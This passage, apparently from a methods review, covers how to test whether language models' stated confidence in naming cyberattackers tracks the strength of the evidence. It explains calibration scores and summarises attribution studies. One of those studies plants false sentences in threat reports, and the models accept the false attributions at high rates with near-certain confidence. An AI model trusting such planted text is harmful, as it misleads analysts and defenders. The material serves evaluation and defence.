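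In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

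Part of this could arise simply because models withhold answers below a certain level of confidence, which would make confidence a better predictor of whether they answer than of whether they are right. To test this, Kumaran took four models that did not reason before answering and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether a model would stand by its answer, but not whether the answer was right.

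In the same four models, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. This advantage disappeared in the reasoning models, where stated confidence was better in four of seven comparisons. For current systems, a stated number is therefore usually the best available measure, though it may partly reflect how willing the model is to commit to an answer. So low confidence and a refusal to name an attacker are not independent signs that the evidence is weak.

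### How the phrasing changes the answer

Xia and colleagues tested how much a model's stated confidence changes when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. They used 11 models and four sets of factual questions. The average standard deviation of a model's confidence in equivalent answers was 1.4 points when they reworded the instruction to answer and 8.7 points when they reworded the question about confidence. The seven versions of the confidence question asked for a "probability", "certainty" or "confidence", used different scales, or offered phrases such as "almost certain". Larger models were more consistent.

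The tone of the conversation also affects the confidence a model reports. Zhang and colleagues put praise, criticism or an irrelevant remark before the questions they asked three models. All three additions raised average confidence, which had been 8.4 out of 10. Praise raised it most, to 8.8, while the correlation between confidence and token probabilities fell from 0.27 to 0.13. Telling the models to report their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

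Example answers in the instructions can also distort the models' confidence scores. The scores varied less when all the examples had the same score, and moved towards the top of the scale when the example scores were very high.

A tester should choose one neutral wording before the test and use it for every version of a case. Repeating part of the test with two other wordings shows how much the result depends on the phrasing. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, asking for confidence did not affect the accuracy of the answers, so adding the question carries little risk.

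### Four standard scores

The usual scores compare confidence with results. In the formulas below, N is the number of cases, p is the model's stated probability that its answer is right, and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong.

The **Brier score** is the average squared error:

**Brier score = (1/N) × sum of (p − o)²**

Lower scores are better. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01, and a wrong one scores 0.81. A model that always says 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating confidence cannot improve a model's expected score, because honest probabilities give the best one.

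The Brier score also depends on how hard the cases are. If a model answers p when the evidence supports a probability of q, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term measures the model's error. A model that correctly answers 0.46 in an ambiguous case can expect a score of 0.25, while one that answers 0.80 when the evidence supports 0.96 can expect 0.06. Lower scores are better, so the first model scores worse even though its answer is correct. Testers should therefore compare Brier scores only between models that answered the same cases.

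**Expected calibration error** (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90%, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin b, which holds n cases:

**ECE = sum over all bins of (n/N) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|**

ECE has several weaknesses. It doesn't show whether the model is too confident or not confident enough, so testers should also report average confidence minus accuracy. Small bins exaggerate the error. In a bin of five cases at 70% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model will be off by 17 points on average. And as Dai and Wang warn, most bins are nearly empty when a model keeps repeating two or three confidence levels.

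**Discrimination** is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

**AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + half the tied pairs) / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer**

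An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the score depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. A model that gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one gets a perfect score, although it is far too confident in its wrong answers.

**Accuracy at a given rate of abstention** shows whether a model's confidence could help a user decide which answers to discard. The tester drops the share a of cases with the lowest confidence and calculates accuracy on the rest:

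**accuracy at abstention rate a = right answers among the cases kept / ((1 − a) × N)**

Suppose a model is right in 35 of 50 cases. At an abstention rate of 20%, the tester drops the ten least confident answers. If eight of those were wrong, the model is right in 33 of the remaining 40, and its accuracy rises from 70% to 82.5%. If its confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were right, accuracy would stay at about 70%.

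This score also doesn't measure the actual level of confidence, and it becomes unreliable when many answers are tied. If a model gives 100% confidence in two-thirds of cases, a tester who wants to keep only the most confident half has to choose among those cases at random. The tester should also report how often the model abstains when left to decide for itself, because the score doesn't show this.

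Xia and colleagues showed that useless confidence estimates can score well. They simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. A rule that always gave 50% confidence had an ECE of zero. Another rule, which used only the question's difficulty and ignored the answer, had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, both of which would look excellent in a published test.

All four scores also reward lucky guesses, such as the answer "Russia, 95%" to the evidence on Olympic Destroyer from February 2018.

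### Evidence sensitivity

To check whether confidence follows the evidence, the tester compares answers to different versions of one incident:

**evidence sensitivity = change in stated confidence / change in supported probability**

Sensitivity is 1 when a model follows the evidence exactly, 0 when it ignores the evidence, and negative when its confidence moves in the wrong direction. The tester should also report the excess, which is stated confidence minus supported probability.

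This example uses the three probabilities calculated earlier for a single matching clue. Model A outputs 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90, while model B outputs 0.71 every time.

| Planting probability | Supported probability | Model A | Excess | Model B | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.95 | −0.01 | 0.71 | −0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.92 | +0.22 | 0.71 | +0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.90 | +0.44 | 0.71 | +0.25 |
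| Average | 0.71 | 0.92 | +0.22 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

Between the first and last rows, model A's confidence falls by 0.05, while the supported probability falls by 0.50. Its sensitivity is therefore 0.05 / 0.50, or 0.1, which means its confidence moves in the right direction but only a tenth as far as it should. The 0.05 change is also smaller than the variation Xia and colleagues found from rewording the confidence question, so it might be unrelated to the evidence. A tester who used only the first version would consider model A almost perfect.

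Model B has almost no average error, but its sensitivity is zero, like that of the earlier model that answered 70% for all twenty case files. Average error alone would make model B look much better than model A, though neither model's confidence tracks the evidence.

A sensitivity of 1 is not enough either. A model that answered 0.76, 0.50 and 0.26 would follow every change exactly but always be underconfident by 20 points. A user who knew this could add 20 points to each answer. No such correction works for model B, because its answers contain no information about the evidence.

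The ratio is unstable when the supported probability hardly changes and undefined when it doesn't change at all, so a reasonable rule is to calculate sensitivity only when that probability changes by at least ten points. For controls, such as swapping the countries or rewording a report, the tester should instead report how much confidence changed, which should be close to zero.

Ranges cause a similar problem. In the ferry case, the evidence supports a confidence between 0.55 and 0.81 when the planting risk is unknown, and 0.46 when the text gives it as 30%. The correct fall is between 9 and 35 points, so if a model's confidence falls by 10 points, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.1. Such a pair can be used to check whether confidence moved in the right direction, but not whether it moved far enough.

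Xia and colleagues also use the word "sensitivity", but they mean whether confidence changes when the model gives an answer with a different meaning to the same question. For stated confidence, the effect was only about three to eight points. A model could do well on their measure even if its confidence didn't respond to a change in the evidence.

### Testing confidence labels

*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) divides analytic confidence into three parts: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the judgement. Analytic confidence is not a probability, so no later event can show that a rating of "moderate" was right.

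In 2007, the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden said that the reactor was obviously part of a weapons programme, but that he could only say so with low confidence because analysts had not found the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to bomb it. Hayden's near-certainty came mainly from background knowledge, so a tester who inferred the confidence label from the probability would have got the label wrong.

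A tester can compare a model's confidence labels with the ones that the rule for low, moderate and high confidence assigns to the same claims. The tester should count labels that are too high and too low separately, at each level. Overall agreement can mislead, because a model that always writes "moderate" is never more than one level off and is right a third of the time if the three levels are equally common.

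Another test is to add new evidence and check whether the model revises its low-confidence judgements more than its higher-confidence ones. This works only if the new evidence concerns the reason for the low confidence. For example, of the two 70% estimates compared earlier, one has low confidence because it rests on a build stamp, which can be forged, and the other has moderate confidence because it rests on a private tool that only two groups have.

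Suppose a laboratory examines both programs. If it proves that the stamp was forged, the first probability could fall from 0.70 to 0.04, as in the calculation for Olympic Destroyer. If it finds that the stamp fits the rest of the program, and this cuts the probability that the stamp was planted from 10% to 1%, the first probability rises to 0.93. Confirming that the private tool is genuine should hardly change the second probability, because nobody seriously doubted that it was.

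By contrast, an independent clue that is five times as likely if someone else was responsible should lower both probabilities from 0.70 to 0.32, whatever the label, because the clue has nothing to do with the stamp or the tool. A model that always revises low-confidence judgements more, regardless of the new evidence, is applying a learned habit rather than weighing the evidence.

### How many cases a test needs

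If a model is right in 70% of 50 cases, the standard error of its accuracy (the typical size of a chance error) is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 points, so its true accuracy could easily be anywhere between 57% and 83%. If its average confidence was 80%, the 10-point gap might be due to chance. A tester would need roughly 150 cases to be likely to detect a gap of that size.

Running the same cases again does not solve this. Ten runs of 50 cases produce 500 answers, for which the formula above gives a standard error of only 2 points. But if the model answers each case the same way every time, the extra runs add no information about its accuracy, and the standard error is still 6.5 points. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for repeated answers to the same case. Clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as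 simple ones, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations.

Results for different versions of one incident are also related, because the versions share a culprit and most of their text. If each incident has m versions and the correlation between their results is r, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)r). With seven versions and a correlation of 0.5, it doubles, so 350 answers from 50 incidents give about as much precision as 88 independent ones.

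The simplest solution is to average the repeated runs of each version, calculate one result per family, and treat the families as the sample. This works particularly well for evidence sensitivity, because comparing versions of one incident cancels out whatever makes that incident easy or hard. If 20 families have an average sensitivity of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.07, which is easily small enough to show that the model reacts too little to the evidence, although 20 cases would be far too few to measure its calibration.

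### What the results reveal

Testers should look for underconfidence as well. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) describes a debate about whether national security officials tend to be overconfident or underconfident. Some scholars suspect underconfidence, because the officials' professional culture discourages them from taking risks in their analysis. Underconfidence can do harm too, for example if a defender fails to act on a well-supported attribution. Language models can also be underconfident. After Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on problems it usually got wrong, its confidence was too low on easier ones.

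| Result | Fault |
|---|---|
| Confidence is too high by a similar amount for strong and weak evidence | General overconfidence, which a fixed correction may reduce |
| Confidence is about right for strong evidence but far too high for weak evidence | The model reacts too little to weaknesses in the evidence |
| Average error and evidence sensitivity are both near zero | The model has found the right average but ignores the individual case |
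| Sensitivity is near 1, but confidence is always too low | Underconfidence |
| Sensitivity is well above 1 | Overreaction to single clues |
| Confidence rises when a second report repeats the same clue | Double counting |
| After proof of a forgery, confidence returns to its starting value instead of falling below it | The model discards the forged clue but misses what the forgery implies |
| Confidence is low for planted and genuine clues alike | Blanket suspicion |
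| AUROC is high, but so is ECE | The model ranks its answers well, but its percentages are wrong |
| Confidence changes with the phrasing of the question as much as with the evidence | The test is partly measuring its own wording |
| The probability is right, but the label is too high | The model confuses likelihood with analytic confidence |
| The number falls when the evidence weakens, but the written report sounds equally sure | Readers of the report will be overconfident even though the number is sound |

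## What tests on threat intelligence have found

Researchers have tested whether language models can name attackers, recognise false flags and give sensible confidence figures, but mostly in separate studies. No published test seems to vary the strength of the evidence for a false flag and score how a model's stated confidence changes. The studies show several faults in the models that make overconfidence likely, although some of the headline figures are weaker evidence than they seem.

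### Finding the attacker's name in a report

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) was among the first studies to measure calibration on threat reports. Earlier studies had found that 83% to 89% of the details models extracted were correct, but on texts of only about 18 to 106 words. The 350 reports in this study averaged 3,009 words, with the longest at 21,569, and described campaigns by 86 groups between 2008 and 2020.

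Researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 to extract the attacker's name, the campaign's start date, the vulnerabilities exploited and the method of entry from threat intelligence reports. The models named the right group in 87% to 89% of cases. Such reports usually name the attacker, so the task mainly tests reading, and a model can do well on it without being able to work out from the evidence who was responsible.

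Mezzi and colleagues measured calibration only for GPT-4o, because they could not get token probabilities from the other two models. They calculated its confidence in each answer by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and did not ask the model how sure it was. The table shows the expected calibration error, where 0 is perfect.

| What GPT-4o extracted | Instructions only | With examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
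|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's name | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Campaign (attacker and start date) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Vulnerabilities | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Method of entry | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Fine-tuning here means further training on 70% of the reports, with the rest kept for testing. It improved calibration for vulnerabilities but worsened it for everything else.

GPT-4o seems to have been too confident, based on its Brier scores. For campaigns, these were 0.26 before fine-tuning and 0.48 after it, almost the same as its calibration errors. If a model is 100% confident in every answer, its Brier score and calibration error both equal its share of wrong answers. GPT-4o's results were fairly close to this, since it got 28% of campaigns wrong before fine-tuning and 42% after it. It was therefore probably near-certain of almost every answer, and its calibration got worse mainly because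 it made more mistakes.

In a second task, Mezzi and colleagues gave the models a group's name and description and asked for facts such as its country of origin. GPT-4o named the right country 70% of the time. Its calibration error for countries doubled from 0.19 to 0.38 when the prompt included examples.

The study tested models from 2024 and took its confidence figures from token probabilities, which can differ greatly from the confidence a model states. It is therefore useful mainly as history. It established that results on short extracts are a poor guide to results on full reports, and that extra training can damage calibration.

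### The same reports with newer models

In October 2026, Qian published a study that tested two low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and a flagship model, GPT-6.1-Sol, on the same collection. This time the models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Qian also repeated each extraction five times to see how often a model gave the same answer.

The results look very poor. On the 93 test reports, DeepSeek and GLM found the right group at least 95% of the time, but only 34% and 28% of the groups they listed counted as correct. On the larger part of the collection, their calibration errors for group names were 0.65 and 0.53. GPT-6.1-Sol was no better overall, with errors between 0.63 and 0.94 for the groups, vulnerabilities and attack techniques Qian tested.

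Much of this comes from the scoring rule. It counts each group a model lists as a separate prediction, but the answer key contains only the main attacker in each campaign. Suppose a report names the attacker and mentions two other groups for comparison, and a model lists all three with 95% confidence. Only one counts as correct, even though all three are in the report. The model's accuracy is 33% and its calibration error is 0.62, about the size of the errors Qian found.

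Qian had other language models examine a sample of 360 extracted details to find out what had gone wrong. When the sample was weighted to represent the full set, 66% of the details were background mentions, such as a group that the report named only for comparison. Another 20% belonged to the incident but were missing from the answer key. Only about 1% had no support in the text, so inventing attackers was not the main problem.

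The 20% count as errors only because the answer key is too narrow. For the background mentions, a high confidence figure is right if it means that the name appears in the report, but much too high if it means that the group carried out the attack. When Qian changed the answer format to ask for the main entities, the average F1 score for groups rose from 0.68 to 0.79 for DeepSeek and from 0.64 to 0.80 for GLM. An unclear task had evidently caused some of the errors.

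Qian's 34% isn't directly comparable with the 87% that Mezzi and colleagues reported earlier for GPT-4o, because the earlier study matched only the main attacker. The difference is therefore not evidence that models have become worse.

The scoring rule does not explain all of the overconfidence. Qian recalculated the results with the corrected labels and found that stated confidence was still much too high. DeepSeek and GLM also used little of the confidence scale, with at least 97% of their figures between 80 and 100.

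DeepSeek's stated confidence was also a poor guide to which group names to trust. About 32% of the names it listed were correct. Keeping only the 30% of names with the highest stated confidence raised that share by 4 percentage points, while keeping the 30% that appeared most often in the report raised it by 37. For GLM, the two methods worked about equally well, with gains of 32 points for stated confidence and 34 for counting appearances.

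Agreement among repeated answers had a calibration error of about 0.26 for both models, much lower than that of stated confidence. But when Qian ranked group names by agreement, 11 of the top 13 were wrong, although the top 30% as a whole were more accurate than average. An analyst who checked only the names with low agreement would have missed these errors.

Asking the models to check their own answers helped GLM but not DeepSeek. DeepSeek judged 93.3% of the correct details to be related to the incident, but also 92.5% of the background mentions. GLM judged 87.1% of the correct details and 50.1% of the background mentions to be related.

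### One false sentence in a report

Qian's experiment most relevant to false flags used 45 altered reports. Each contained one invented sentence that matched the style of the original but contradicted the facts. In one version, the sentence attributed the incident to an unrelated organisation. DeepSeek accepted the false attribution in 73.3% of the reports and GLM in 95.6%.

The range of 95.6% to 100% in the study's abstract is for a false vulnerability, which the two models accepted even more often. The figures for organisations are also imprecise because they are based on only 45 reports, so DeepSeek's true rate could be anywhere between about 59% and 84%.

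| Inserted sentence | Result | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes the incident to a false organisation | Model accepts the organisation | 73.3% | 95.6% |
| Links a false vulnerability to the incident | Model accepts the vulnerability | 95.6% | 100% |
| Mentions a false vulnerability but says it is unrelated | Model links it to the incident anyway | 26.7% | 4.5% |
| Withdraws the true vulnerability | Model drops it | 34.1% | 76.2% |

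Qian could not distinguish the models' stated confidence in the false entries they accepted from their confidence in true entries. For the accepted false entries, DeepSeek's confidence averaged 98% and GLM's about 86%. Qian did not report confidence in the false organisations separately, so the finding may not apply equally to them.

The two models accepted the false vulnerability far less often when the false sentence said it was unrelated to the incident. But when they linked it to the incident anyway, their average stated confidence was still 98%.

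Accepting the false sentence may not always have been a mistake. A model that extracts information from a report should normally believe what the report says, and a sentence that withdraws a finding is a good reason to drop that finding. However, the rest of each altered report still supported the original account. A careful reader would have mentioned the contradiction and been less confident that either organisation was responsible. The experiment shows that confidence did not reflect this conflict, but Qian did not work out how much lower it should have been.

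The experiment's inserted sentence is also more like a conflicting report, or a fake article that a model finds online, than a clue planted by hackers. Hackers can copy another group's code, but they usually can't edit a security company's report.

GPT-6.1-Sol was not run on this test because it would have cost too much. Its poor results on the unaltered reports do not show how it would have handled the false sentences. A stronger model might be better at detecting a sentence that contradicts the rest of a long document.

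### Recognising false flags

Meng and colleagues tested false-flag detection directly, with about 900 yes-or-no questions about whether a trace was intentionally misleading, for example because someone had planted text that imitated another group's tools. GPT-5 had the highest F1 score, 0.679, barely ahead of Llama 3.1 70B, a much older open model, at 0.672. The seven models specialised in cybersecurity scored between 0.286 and 0.582, so their extra training did not help much on this task.

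GPT-5 scored much higher at choosing the most plausible attacker from a list, with an accuracy of 0.892. That accuracy is not comparable with the F1 score, which depends on how many of the questions involve a false flag. Models may be able to name attackers but unable to spot deception, but comparing these two numbers can't establish that.

Meng and colleagues do not report what proportion of the cases were false flags. Calling every case a false flag would score 0.46 if 30% were, 0.67 if half were, and 0.82 if 70% were. GPT-5's score could therefore be clearly better or clearly worse than the score from this simple strategy.

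The source of the correct answers is also unclear. According to the study's appendices, the researchers drew on four existing benchmarks and several public databases, converted the questions into scenarios, and checked some details, such as whether different attacks had shared servers. They do not explain how they decided that a clue was a false flag. If the answers came from published reports, the test could include only false flags that somebody had already exposed.

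The researchers told the models to use only the supplied material and allowed them to reply that they needed more context. They also asked the models to rate the likelihood of a false flag from 0 to 1, list the signals for and against one, and give a separate confidence figure. These are almost exactly the data needed to measure overconfidence, but the researchers published only F1 scores for this task.

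Another task in the test, misleadingly named "evidence weighting", asks the model to explain which evidence best supports a conclusion. The scoring uses BLEU, a measure that counts phrases matching a reference answer. GPT-5 scored 0.362. A model could lose points for a good explanation worded differently from the reference, and a high score would not show that it had given each clue the right weight.

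In one failure, an attribution system merged two groups' campaigns and assigned both to one group, even though the malware and the targeted industries differed. The two groups had used the same public attack script and briefly shared servers at the same hosting company, and one had deliberately imitated the other's working rhythm. In another failure, a model that received conflicting reports switched between two suspects within a single answer.

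### What improved the scores

Meng and colleagues also tried to reduce these errors. Their first method makes several copies of a case and changes details that they believe should not affect the answer, such as the date or the victim's industry, while keeping the attackers' methods and tools the same. It then combines the model's answers to all the copies, giving less weight to uncertain ones.

| Model | False-flag F1 score | With the altered copies |
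|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.679 | 0.767 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.672 | 0.754 |
| DeepHat, the best specialised model | 0.582 | 0.660 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.501 | 0.609 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.486 | 0.598 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.459 | 0.574 |
| Lily-Cybersecurity-7B | 0.286 | 0.354 |

All 15 models improved, by 0.068 to 0.115. Meng and colleagues conclude that misleading associations were the main cause of the errors. But they compared their method, which combines answers to versions of a case with changed details, only with a single ordinary answer. Combining several answers often helps by itself, so they would also need to test combined answers to the unchanged case to show that changing the details made the difference.

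The method also treats some evidence as noise. ESET, for example, cited the choice of victim as evidence that Sandworm was behind the Polish attack. If a model's answer changes when the test replaces that victim with a bank, the model may be using the evidence correctly. The method is more reliable for details that are irrelevant to attribution, such as a report's publication date.

A second set of defences filters the documents before the model reads them and adds rules to the prompt. The filter removes near-duplicate reports and prioritises recent, corroborated ones. One rule requires the model to check whether an indicator is specific to one attacker or in common use. Another requires several sources for any high-confidence claim.

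With both the filter and the rules, failures from conflicting reports fell from 25.4% to 4.2% of cases in general-purpose models, and failures from reused indicators fell from 2.8% to 0.7%. These figures cover many tasks, including recommending software updates, and Meng and colleagues give no separate result for false flags. People checked only a small share of the cases. The defences look promising, but the study does not show whether they made anyone's confidence more accurate.

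### ChatGPT and the WhisperGate attack

Adamov and Carlsson (2025), in *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, tested ChatGPT on a real attack that had misled human analysts. In January 2022, hackers attacked Ukrainian government organisations with the WhisperGate wiper. They also defaced government websites with messages in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish and pretended to be Polish.

ESET attributed the attack to Sandworm with "varying degrees of confidence", and Adamov's own earlier research had also pointed to Sandworm. In 2023, Microsoft attributed it to a separate group linked to the GRU. An American indictment unsealed in September 2024 charged five officers of the GRU's Unit 29155 and a civilian. Researchers call this group Ember Bear, and Adamov and Carlsson treat it as the right answer.

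In one test, researchers gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, a file of indicators and techniques from a cyberattack and asked for the five most likely attackers, with percentages. It put Sandworm first and did not list Ember Bear. After the researchers added intelligence reports about Ember Bear to the conversation, ChatGPT put Ember Bear first.

| Suspect | First answer | After the Ember Bear reports |
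|---|---|---|
| Ember Bear | Not listed | 85% |
| Sandworm | 80% | 75% |
| APT29 | 70% | 65% |
| Gamaredon | 65% | 55% |
| Wizard Spider | 60% | 60% |
| Lazarus | 55% | Not listed |
| Total | 330% | 340% |

Adamov and Carlsson call the second step fine-tuning and conclude that AI with proper fine-tuning can solve the attribution problem. But they only added documents to the conversation, whereas fine-tuning usually means retraining the model. More importantly, the added material seems to have given away the answer. ChatGPT's second reply began with a reference to the "additional information that the data is associated with Ember Bear" and then named Ember Bear.

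The first test was also flawed. The file contained no group names, but it did name the WhisperGate malware. ChatGPT justified its choice partly on the grounds that others had linked WhisperGate to Sandworm, so it was repeating an early attribution from its training data. It also treated Sandworm and APT28 as the same group, although they are different GRU units.

Giving a model background reports can be fair. The file mentioned SaintBot, a program that Ember Bear is known to use, and an analyst who didn't know this would need to look it up. To test whether the model was weighing that link, the researchers could have added equally detailed reports on Sandworm and on a group that was not involved. If ChatGPT had then blamed whichever group it had read about, its answer would have had little to do with the evidence.

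The percentages in each answer also add up to far more than 100%, so they cannot be the probabilities that each group alone was responsible. Scaled down to total 100%, Sandworm's 80% in the first answer becomes 24%, and Ember Bear's 85% in the second becomes 25%. There is no reason to think the scaled figures are correct, but the size of the drop shows how little the original percentages mean. Someone who read only "85% Ember Bear" in a report could not see that the percentages add up to more than 100%.

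Adamov and Carlsson also trained eight conventional classifiers on profiles of ten groups linked to Russia. Five favoured Sandworm and three favoured Ember Bear. One gave Sandworm a score of 94%, while another gave Ember Bear 92%. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/49, so they are probably the shares of 49 indicators that each classifier assigned to a group, rather than probabilities that the group carried out the attack.

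The study covered only one attack, so it can't show how often the method works, but it does illustrate how much a confident answer can depend on the choice of background documents. ChatGPT's first answer got the country and the agency right, since Sandworm and Ember Bear both belong to the GRU.

### Naming the attacker from indicators

The tests of *AURA*, an attribution system built around language models, come closer to real attribution. The system searches a library of 2,199 threat reports for cases that resemble a new attack. A model then names the two most likely groups and countries and explains its choice. The researchers used GPT-4o to reduce each of the 30 test reports to a list of techniques, tools, malware, indicators and dates.

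| Model | Right group first | Right group in top two | Right country first | Right country in top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.3% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 100% |

More than 150 groups were possible, so these results are much better than chance. But the scoring was lenient, because each model made three attempts at every case and needed only one to be right. GPT-4o's score of 63.3% would mean it was right on 28% of single attempts if the attempts were independent, or 63.3% if it always gave the same answer. The real figure is probably in between, though it is uncertain with only 30 reports. A user who gets a single answer should expect lower accuracy than the table suggests.

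The system identified countries more accurately than groups because many of its mistakes named another group from the same country. It attributed an APT28 attack to APT29, both of which are Russian, and a Lazarus attack to Kimsuky, both of which are North Korean. In each case, it ranked the correct group second. These two answers would justify much more confidence in the country than in the group, but the study did not score any confidence figures.

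The researchers had GPT-4o rate how well the explanations were written on a scale from 1 to 10. The average scores were 8.9 for fluency and 8.7 for coherence. GPT-4o did not have to check whether the attribution was right or whether the evidence supported it. The explanation for blaming Kimsuky, for example, is clear and plausible, and cites the South Korean targets and web addresses that imitated a Korean email provider. Readers could easily take good writing like this as a sign of good evidence.

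Broader benchmarks test attribution alongside other tasks. CTIBench, which Alam and colleagues published in 2024, has 5,610 items in five tasks and relies mainly on multiple-choice questions. Some of the same researchers worked on AthenaBench, a 2025 benchmark that they describe as dynamic. CyberThreat-Eval is closer to real analysis because it includes report-writing tasks. A high score on any of these benchmarks would not by itself show that a model becomes less confident when a clue could be forged.

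### The test that is still missing

A direct test would include evidence that may have been planted, a set of related cases in which the strength of that evidence changes by a known amount, and a score for the model's stated confidence. None of these five studies includes all three.

| Study | Planted or false evidence | Strength changed by a known amount | Confidence scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mezzi and colleagues | No | No | Token probabilities only |
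| Qian | One false sentence per report | No | Yes |
| Meng and colleagues | Yes | No | Requested, but no results published for false flags |
| Adamov and Carlsson | A real attack with a false flag, which the test did not examine | No | Percentages reported but not scored |
| *AURA* | No | No | No |

Outsiders cannot tell from published tests how far a current flagship model's confidence falls when the chance that a clue was planted rises from, say, 1% to 30%. A recent or unpublished study may have measured this, since security companies and AI developers do not release all their tests.

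## Why confidence may not follow the evidence

In experiments outside threat intelligence, researchers have changed one feature of the evidence at a time and recorded how models responded. The results help separate several possible causes of overconfidence.

### Weak, missing and conflicting evidence

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, on 45 invented cases of patients with memory problems caused by either Alzheimer's disease or depression. The clues favoured one diagnosis strongly, moderately or not at all. They were consistent in a third of the cases and conflicting in another third, and the remaining third lacked useful information such as test results. Each case appeared in three prompt formats, making 135 trials. In each trial, the model chose a diagnosis and stated the probability that it was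 right.

The model's confidence moved in the right direction. Each extra point of net evidence on Nazzal's scale raised it by 1.1 percentage points, and missing information lowered it by 4.8 points. Conflicting information lowered it by only 0.1 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.94).

The model did react to contrary clues, however. Its average confidence was 81% in the consistent cases, 77% in the conflicting ones and 71% when information was missing. Contrary clues also weakened the net evidence, and once Nazzal adjusted for this, conflict had no further effect on confidence. This may be the correct response, because if all clues are independent and equally strong, five for a diagnosis and two against it support the same probability as three for it and none against.

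A clearer fault is that the model's confidence varied too little. When the clues were balanced, each diagnosis had a probability of roughly 50%, but its average confidence was between 64% and 71%. When the clues were strong, the model was always right, but its confidence averaged only 75% to 85%.

The model did worst on cases that mixed moderate evidence of Alzheimer's with signs of depression. It was right in four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Those trials used only three different cases, so they are weak evidence of a general problem.

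Like medical diagnosis, attribution involves rival explanations and missing data, but attackers can also plant false evidence, which doctors rarely face. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, did much better. It got every case with a known answer right, and its average confidence was 79%.

### Noticing a weakness without using it

A model may miss a weakness in the evidence, or notice it but give it no weight. *What Counts as Evidence?* tests these possibilities separately. In its fictional worlds, two observers disagree about a fact. One was right in seven of eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. In one conversation, the model is asked which observer has the better record. In another, it is asked which report to believe. The researchers then swap the records and measure how far the model's choices shift.

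They put 24,000 questions to each of 13 models. These are some of the results from the 300 most tightly controlled worlds:

| Model | Identified the better record | Shift when the records were swapped | Shift when reports had separate origins instead of a shared one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
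| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 point |

If nothing else distinguishes the reports, a reader should always believe the observer with the better record, so switching which observer has that record should shift choices by 100 points. Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified that observer, but this had no effect on its choices. In Qwen3.5-27B, changing the order of the text shifted choices by 44 points, almost as much as changing when the events happened (52 points).

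The researchers then tried to make three Qwen models give the records more weight. Restating the relevant facts raised the shift from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Adding a rule for weighing evidence brought both shifts to about 65 points. The two models could therefore use the information but usually didn't. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, never shifted by more than 1 point.

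These results concern choices, not stated confidence. If an observer who is right seven times in eight is contradicted by one who is right half the time, the first observer's claim has at most about an 88% chance of being correct. A model that always chooses the more reliable observer's claim but states 99% confidence would still be overconfident.

The same failure could easily occur in attribution. A model might correctly explain that anyone could copy a build stamp, then still give a 90% probability that the suspect was responsible. A tester can check for this by asking the model in a separate conversation whether someone else could have produced the clue.

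### Losing track of the amount of evidence

One head in two coin tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest that the next toss has a 50% chance of heads. If every possible bias was equally likely at the start, one more head should raise the estimate to 60% for the short series but only to 51% for the long one. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this difference to test whether models track how much evidence supports an estimate.

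They gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the results of 64 tosses. Some prompts listed every toss and others gave only the totals. The models then saw 16 new tosses. The researchers calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth to each model:

**weight = number of new tosses × (influence of the old evidence / influence of the new tosses)**

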